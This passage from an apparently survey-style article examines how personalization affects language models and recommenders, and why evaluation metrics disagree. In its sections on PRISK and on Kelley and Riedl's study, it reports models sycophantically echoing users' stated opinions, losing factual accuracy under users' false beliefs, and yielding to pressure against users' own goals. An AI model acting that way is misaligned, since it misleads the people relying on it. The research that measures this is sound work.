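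The breakage rate also has to be read together with alignment failure, because a system that ignored every preference would have a breakage rate of zero. Okite and colleagues tried to protect factual accuracy by having the model answer without the preference and then edit the answer to suit the user. This lowered Qwen3 8B's breakage rate from 16.4% to 2.4% but raised its alignment failure from 7.2% to 26.1%. Its robustness error therefore rose from 20.5% to 27.4%, although the method helped several other models.

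These preferences concerned only presentation, but a user's false belief about the answer can do more harm. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added such beliefs to factual questions as memories of earlier conversations. The factual accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

General information about the user seems to reduce accuracy much less than the user's stated beliefs do. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) told nine models that the user strongly believed a wrong answer to a philosophy or law question. Factual accuracy fell by an average of 14 to 15 percentage points. Adding a description of the user's age, education and personality lowered it by only about one more point.

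### Irrelevant details, fewer options and agreement

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, covers harms beyond wrong answers. Its framework, PRISK, tests 13 models with and without a user profile and memories of earlier conversations. The profiles include age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memories are on a related subject but never contain the answer.

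PRISK has three main measures, each from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less of the unwanted change:

- **Irrelevant personalization:** a model judge rates whether the response contains personal details that the question doesn't call for.
- **Useful-item recall:** this is the share of the options useful to a particular person that the response mentions.
- **Sycophancy:** a model judge rates whether the response is as balanced as a generic one or leans toward the user's opinion.

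The table shows the averages for the 13 models, along with human annotators' ratings of how useful the responses were, from 1 to 5.

| Measure | No user context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization score | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Usefulness | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
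| Sycophancy score | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |
| Usefulness | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Profiles lowered all three scores more than memories did. Usefulness changed little and sometimes rose while the scores fell, so a large drop on PRISK doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer. The researchers present the scores as measures of change, which may be good or bad depending on the application. Average usefulness can also hide differences between users. For example, *UXBench Pro* found that profiles helped some groups and not others.

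The test for irrelevant personalization uses questions whose answers don't depend on the user. It penalizes models that adapt their answers anyway, and a good score is 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6 with both kinds of context, compared with 96.5 for GPT-5.4 mini. When asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared it to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer. It also ended an explanation of balance sheets by suggesting counseling to an anxious new parent. The score penalizes both answers, although the comparison to crime statistics might help someone understand GDP. Profiles also lowered factual accuracy on standard benchmarks by up to 4.3%.

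Useful-item recall has no obvious target score. To compute it, the researchers collected the options that a model gave 50 invented people in answer to the same request for advice. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each person. A response that listed every option useful to the person would score 100%, but someone asking for ways to earn extra money may want three good ideas rather than 30. In one published example, a personalized response included six of 13 useful options and scored 46%, although it had one more than the generic response. A fairer test would compare responses of the same length and give more weight to the options that suit the person best.

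PRISK's attribute exclusion rate comes closer to separating sensible selection from unfair omission:

exclusion rate for people with an attribute − exclusion rate for everyone else,

where an exclusion is a useful option that the response leaves out. If responses omit freelance photography for 60% of the women who could use it and 30% of the men, the difference is 0.30. A good score is close to 0. On the question about extra income, models steered women toward crafts and people in poor health away from consulting. But this analysis compared 42 options for each attribute, so a few of the differences could be due to chance.

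The sycophancy score can't reliably separate justified changes from harmful ones either. The judge is told to give the lowest score to any response that explicitly mentions the user's preference, even if the response then challenges that preference. Some models also scored poorly without any user context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0 without context and 12.4 with both kinds of context, so only the drop can be due to personalization.

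A separate experiment gives stronger evidence of harm. When the researchers reversed preferences in the profiles, so that a user who had favored one view now favored its opposite, 94.8% of the responses also reversed direction. In such cases, someone who asks for an assessment of a philosopher gets an answer that repeats their own opinion.

Models were also told to consider whether the user context was necessary before answering. This improved Claude Haiku 4.5's irrelevant personalization score from 15.6 to 91.0, but its useful-item recall only from 30.6 to 38.9. Models can apparently stop mentioning personal details more easily than they can stop those details from affecting their recommendations.

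### Warmth and independence

Kelley and Riedl distinguish two ways a model can adapt to its user. Affective alignment concerns tone, such as validating the user's feelings. Epistemic alignment concerns beliefs, such as accepting the user's assumptions or giving up a position under pressure. They argue that personalization should ideally change only the tone.

Nine models answered requests with and without a description of an invented user, whose traits were chosen at random. A model judge then picked which of the two responses showed more of a given quality. The table shows how often it picked the personalized one, so 50% means no difference on average.

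| Quality | Personal advice | Moral judgment | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% | – |
| Hedging | 70.0% | 68.3% | – |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Responsibility placed on the user | – | 50.3% | – |
| Openness to the user's position | – | – | 70.4% |

Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect of personalization depends on the model's role. As an adviser, a personalized model was warmer but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. As a debating partner, it became more open to the user's position. When judging a personal conflict, it became warmer without changing how much it blamed the user.

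The evidence for this difference between roles is weaker than it looks in the table. In debates, the judge's instructions defined openness as hedging, asking questions and sounding less confident. The 70.4% therefore mostly measures tone, and it is close to the figures for hedging in the other settings. Openness also rose when the user agreed with the model, so it can't just mean giving in. The settings differed in their questions and measures as well as in the model's role, and a cleaner test would change only the role.

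None of these percentages has a target that is right for every request. More emotional validation may help someone in distress and annoy someone who wants a quick answer. Questioning a user's framing is good only if the framing is wrong. Because the traits were random, some of the advice may have challenged users based on irrelevant details, which PRISK would penalize. For moral judgments, 50% is the right target if the verdict shouldn't depend on who is asking, but reaching that target doesn't show that the verdict is correct. Reddit readers had judged the user at fault in all of these cases, and the generic and personalized responses could have been equally lenient.

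Unlike PERG, the study includes a neutral-text control. In debates with Qwen3 235B, a passage on Washington, DC, about as long as a user description, had no significant effect on openness, while a sentence or two of demographic information was enough to raise it.

Kelley and Riedl also measured changes of position directly, in ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B. Telling the defending copy about its opponent didn't significantly increase how often it switched sides. It switched more often only when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, which changed the arguments as well as the user context. The defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if the arguments were compelling, so some of the switches may have been reasonable.

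In another version, simulated users had a long-term goal, such as keeping to a budget, but pressed for something that would undermine it. Again, the model gave in more often only when the users argued from personal experience. A good score here is zero, because giving in works against the user's own goal.

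## Results when several metrics score the same systems

The table gives the scores of the three summarizers for Alice and Bob on four metrics.

| Metric | Same | Off-target | Fitted | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Same |
| Responsiveness | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | Off-target |
| P-Accuracy | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.33 | Fitted |
| PerSEval | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Fitted |

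Accuracy and responsiveness rank the systems in opposite orders, so their Kendall correlation is −1. The two combined scores, P-Accuracy and PerSEval, both rank System Fitted first.

Metrics disagree about real systems too. The main reasons are that they may measure different quantities, use different distance measures, rely on different raters, compare systems against different baselines, or rank too few systems to produce a stable order. A better metric can remove only some of these disagreements.

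### Different quantities

A model that remembers a lot about its users doesn't necessarily give replies they like. In *LikeBench*, Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2025 talk with 50 simulated users over ten sessions of five turns each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the users and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as length, formality and humor. Afterwards, each model listed what it had learned about the user, and the researchers checked the list.

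Qwen3 235B remembered more facts per user than DeepSeek R1 (43 compared with 17), and a larger share of them were correct (93% compared with 86%). But DeepSeek R1's replies had a higher average rating, 3.67 compared with 2.87 on a scale that starts at 1.

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 differed most on whether their replies were a suitable length, scoring 3.65 and 2.31 respectively. They differed by only about 0.6 points on bringing up personal details from earlier, which depends more on memory. A more precise memory test wouldn't remove the disagreement between the metrics, because a model can know everything about a user and still write replies that are too long. But GPT-5 did well on memory and also had the highest likability score, 3.94.

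Even on likability alone, the models rank differently by average rating than by improvement over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved fastest over the first three sessions, by 0.16 points per session, but had the steepest decline of the five models in the overall figures.

A recommender's accuracy doesn't show how much of the catalogue its users see. *Sensory-Aware Sequential Recommendation via Review-Distilled Representations* (2026) measured this for a method that reorders recommendations, in 20 combinations of product category and underlying recommender. Reordering reduced catalogue coverage, the share of items that appear on at least one user's list, in 16 of the 20, and average coverage fell from 83% to 78%. Novelty, measured as −log₂ of each recommended item's share of past interactions, fell from 12.22 to 12.14, which means the typical recommended item was about 6% more popular.

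Coverage and variety can also rank systems differently. A music service that recommends 1,000 rock songs covers more of its catalogue than one that recommends 100 songs spread over ten genres, but its recommendations are less varied. On Spotify data, *DPE-Rec* (2026) found that its recommender spread its choices more evenly over groups of similar items than a rival, DDBC, did, but covered less of the catalogue.

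*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, a 2026 comparison of ChatGPT with conventional recommenders, reports accuracy, diversity, coverage and novelty. On MovieLens, ChatGPT-4 had an nDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for RP³β, a conventional recommender that uses other people's choices. On a dataset of books, ChatGPT-4's recommendations were more novel than those of every conventional method based on other users' choices or on item descriptions. Because these results come from different datasets, they alone don't show that changing the metric reverses the systems' ranking. But nDCG doesn't measure novelty, so a service has to decide how much accuracy and how much novelty it wants.

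### Different distances

Two metrics that both measure closeness to the user's own text may still disagree. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a summary can get perfect recall by including everything that either of two readers wants, or perfect precision by including only what both want. Suppose each reader's reference summary has ten words, four of which appear in both. A 16-word text containing every word from both references has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.63 for each reader. A text containing only the four shared words has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.40. The long text scores higher on recall and the short one on precision, though neither is adapted to its reader.

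Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, found such disagreements in the scores of 14 methods of generating text with Qwen3-8B. The table shows results for five of them on Reddit posts. EmbScore is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated post and the user's own. The last two columns give the share of generated posts that satisfied every rule on a list written for the user. An ordinary language model wrote the rules for the first of these columns, and a model trained for the task wrote them for the second.

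| Method | ROUGE-1 | EmbScore | Met all ordinary rules | Met all learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user context | 0.195 | 0.487 | 42% | 22% |
| Past posts in the prompt | 0.267 | 0.435 | 62% | 27% |
| Training on users' posts | 0.326 | 0.576 | 80% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.343 | 0.508 | 89% | 27% |
| Both kinds of training | 0.365 | 0.602 | 90% | 77% |
| The user's actual post | – | – | 89% | 85% |

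Adding past posts to the prompt raised ROUGE-1 by 37% but lowered EmbScore by 11%, so whether user context helped depends on the metric. The old posts may have shown the model how long a post should be while drawing it away from the new topic.

Metrics based on word overlap can also disagree with each other. On Amazon reviews, a training method called NextQuill ranked first of the 14 methods on ROUGE-L, BLEU, BERTScore and EmbScore, but seventh on ROUGE-1 and METEOR. Three of the six methods above it on those two metrics were trained with a reward equal to the sum of ROUGE-1 and METEOR, so the higher scores of those three are weak evidence that they write more like the user.

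Qiu and colleagues propose PARL, which replaces a fixed distance measure with rules for each user. A language model reads up to ten of the user's recent texts and writes rules that another model can check with a yes or no. For one film reviewer, the rules required casual language, run-on sentences, and judgments based on a film's entertainment value and suitability for families. A filter removes any rule that the user's past texts don't consistently satisfy.

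Reinforcement learning then favors rules that separate the user's newest text from the outputs of competing methods. For each competing output, the researchers compute

S(20 × (score of the user's text − score of the competing output)),

where S is the sigmoid and a score is the average probability that the text satisfies a rule. They multiply the results for five competing outputs. If the user's text scores 0.9 and every competitor scores 0.8, the product is about 0.53. If they all score 0.9, it is only 0.03, so the model gains little from rules that any decent text would satisfy.

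Posts produced with reinforcement learning satisfied the ordinary rules as often as users' actual posts did, but only 27% satisfied all the learned rules. Part of the drop occurs because a post has to satisfy all of a user's rules, and users had an average of 4.6 learned rules and 1.2 ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning satisfied 72% of individual learned rules, compared with 62% for adding past posts to the prompt, although the two methods tie in the table.

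The comparison also favors the user's own text by design, because PARL trained against the same five competing methods that appear in the table. The low score for reinforcement learning does extend to GSPO, a closely related method that was not among those five. Its posts satisfied all the learned rules 35% of the time. But nobody asked the users whether the rules describe what they want.

In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) argue that correlation with human ratings, the usual test of a metric, is a poor one for three reasons. It assumes that a metric relates to the ratings in the same way everywhere, it is sensitive to ties, and it doesn't show how closely people agree with one another.

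They had language models rewrite texts in the style of another text, in ten languages. Three people rated each rewrite on its style, its faithfulness to the source text, its leakage (content copied from the style example) and its usability. The researchers tested 32 metrics, including 21 model judges. For each language and quality, they trained a regression model to predict the ratings from a metric's scores, then measured its average error on texts it had not seen:

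metric quality = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E_H).

E is the error with the metric, E₀ is the error from always predicting the average rating, and E_H is the error of one annotator in predicting the other two. If E = 0.7, E₀ = 1.0 and E_H = 0.4 points, the metric's quality is (1.0 − 0.7)/(1.0 − 0.4) = 0.5, halfway between a constant guess and a human annotator.

| Metric | Style, rank correlation | Style, quality | Faithfulness, quality | Leakage, quality | Usability, quality |
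|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE (embeddings) | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.73 | – |
| Word-for-word overlap | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.69 | – |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| All metrics combined | – | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

On style, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest correlation of all 32 metrics, but LaBSE and word-for-word overlap did better in the regression test. LaBSE's scores correlated positively with the style ratings in most languages but negatively in Frisian and Japanese, so its average correlation was close to zero. The regression avoids this problem by fitting the direction separately for each language, and averaging the absolute correlations would also avoid it. With either method, an evaluator needs human ratings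 in a new language to interpret LaBSE's scores there.

No metric did best on everything. Among those that covered all ten languages, LaBSE led on leakage, GPT-5.5 on faithfulness and Claude Opus 4.8 on usability. Combining all the metrics helped most on style, where each seems to capture a different part of what people notice. A better metric can therefore remove some of the disagreement between distances, though perhaps not everywhere. LaBSE's quality on style was 1.0 in Filipino but 0 in English. Combining model judges didn't help in English either.

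These tests rate single texts, and a metric that is unreliable on single texts may still rank systems correctly when its scores are averaged over thousands of texts, if its errors are random. Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favor one system.

### Different raters

Changing the judge can change the result as much as changing the metric. In Jangra and de Wynter's test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's style ratings correlated with people's at 0.40, compared with 0.10 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. How the judge scores also matters. When Qiu and colleagues had a model read a user's history and give each Reddit post a single score, it rated generic posts from some methods above the user's own.

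LikeBench has only one rater, a user simulated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its likability scores could reflect that model's preferences. The researchers compared the scores with their own reading of conversations for five of the 50 profiles and report strong agreement but give no figures. They also found no sign that Claude favored itself, since it ranked fourth of five. It could still have been biased, because an impartial rater might have ranked it fifth.

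Disagreement among annotators also affects metric scores. On style and usability, Jangra and de Wynter's metrics did worse in languages where annotators agreed more (correlation −0.71), because consistent annotators are harder to match. For usability in Japanese, some metrics scored above 1 because one annotator often disagreed with the other two.

Asking the actual users would remove the guesswork but not the real differences between users.

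### Different baselines

Some disagreements disappear once evaluators use the same baseline. For example, ProbS gained most on one dataset when the baseline was random lists, but on a different dataset when the baseline was popular items. Both comparisons used the same precision scores, so a better accuracy metric wouldn't make them agree.

On Reddit posts, Qiu and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 rises from 0.195 for the untrained model without user context to 0.326 for a model trained on users' posts and given each user's history in its prompt. This gain of 0.131 combines what the model learned about writing Reddit posts in general with what it learned about the user, and the study includes no model trained without histories to help separate the two. Adding past posts to the untrained model's prompt raises ROUGE-1 by 0.072, but they might add more or less after training.

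### Too few systems, or an uneven mix

Two unrelated rankings of three systems have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly and the same chance of being exact opposites. With five systems, as in LikeBench, only a rank correlation of 1 or −1 is significant at the 5% level. LikeBench can show that one model with a better memory was less likable, but not how memory and likability are related in general.

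Scoring more systems adds little evidence about whether metrics agree if the systems fall into two obvious groups. Across all 14 of Qiu and colleagues' methods, ROUGE-1 and EmbScore on Amazon reviews have a Spearman correlation of 0.78, calculated from the published scores. But on both metrics, every method that involved training beats every method that didn't, which determines the order of 49 of the 91 pairs of methods. Among the seven methods with training, the correlation is −0.54. Seven methods are too few to show that the metrics really move in opposite directions, but the correlation of 0.78 isn't much evidence that they agree on the best method.

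Rankings can also change from one dataset to another when the metric stays the same. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran 14 recommenders on 89 datasets and scored them all with nDCG for lists of ten. They compared each dataset's ranking with an overall ranking based on average scores. The Kendall correlation averaged 0.54, so the two rankings agreed on about 77% of pairs of recommenders on average. Two of the 14 recommenders choose items at random. If those two always came last, the rankings would agree on only about 68% of pairs among the other 12.

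Averaging scores may cause some of this disagreement, because datasets with high scores count for more. Suppose recommender A scores 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10 on three datasets, while B scores 0.40, 0.12 and 0.12. A has the higher average, but B wins on two of the three. Grishina and colleagues instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each recommender a strength p and fits the strengths to the number of wins:

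probability that A beats B = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Combining the scores differently raised the average correlation only from 0.54 to 0.57, so most of the disagreement doesn't come from how the researchers combined them. They found that the ranking depends on features of the data, such as how many items each user has rated and whether the order of past choices helps predict the next one. A service choosing a recommender would learn more from datasets that resemble its own than from an overall ranking.
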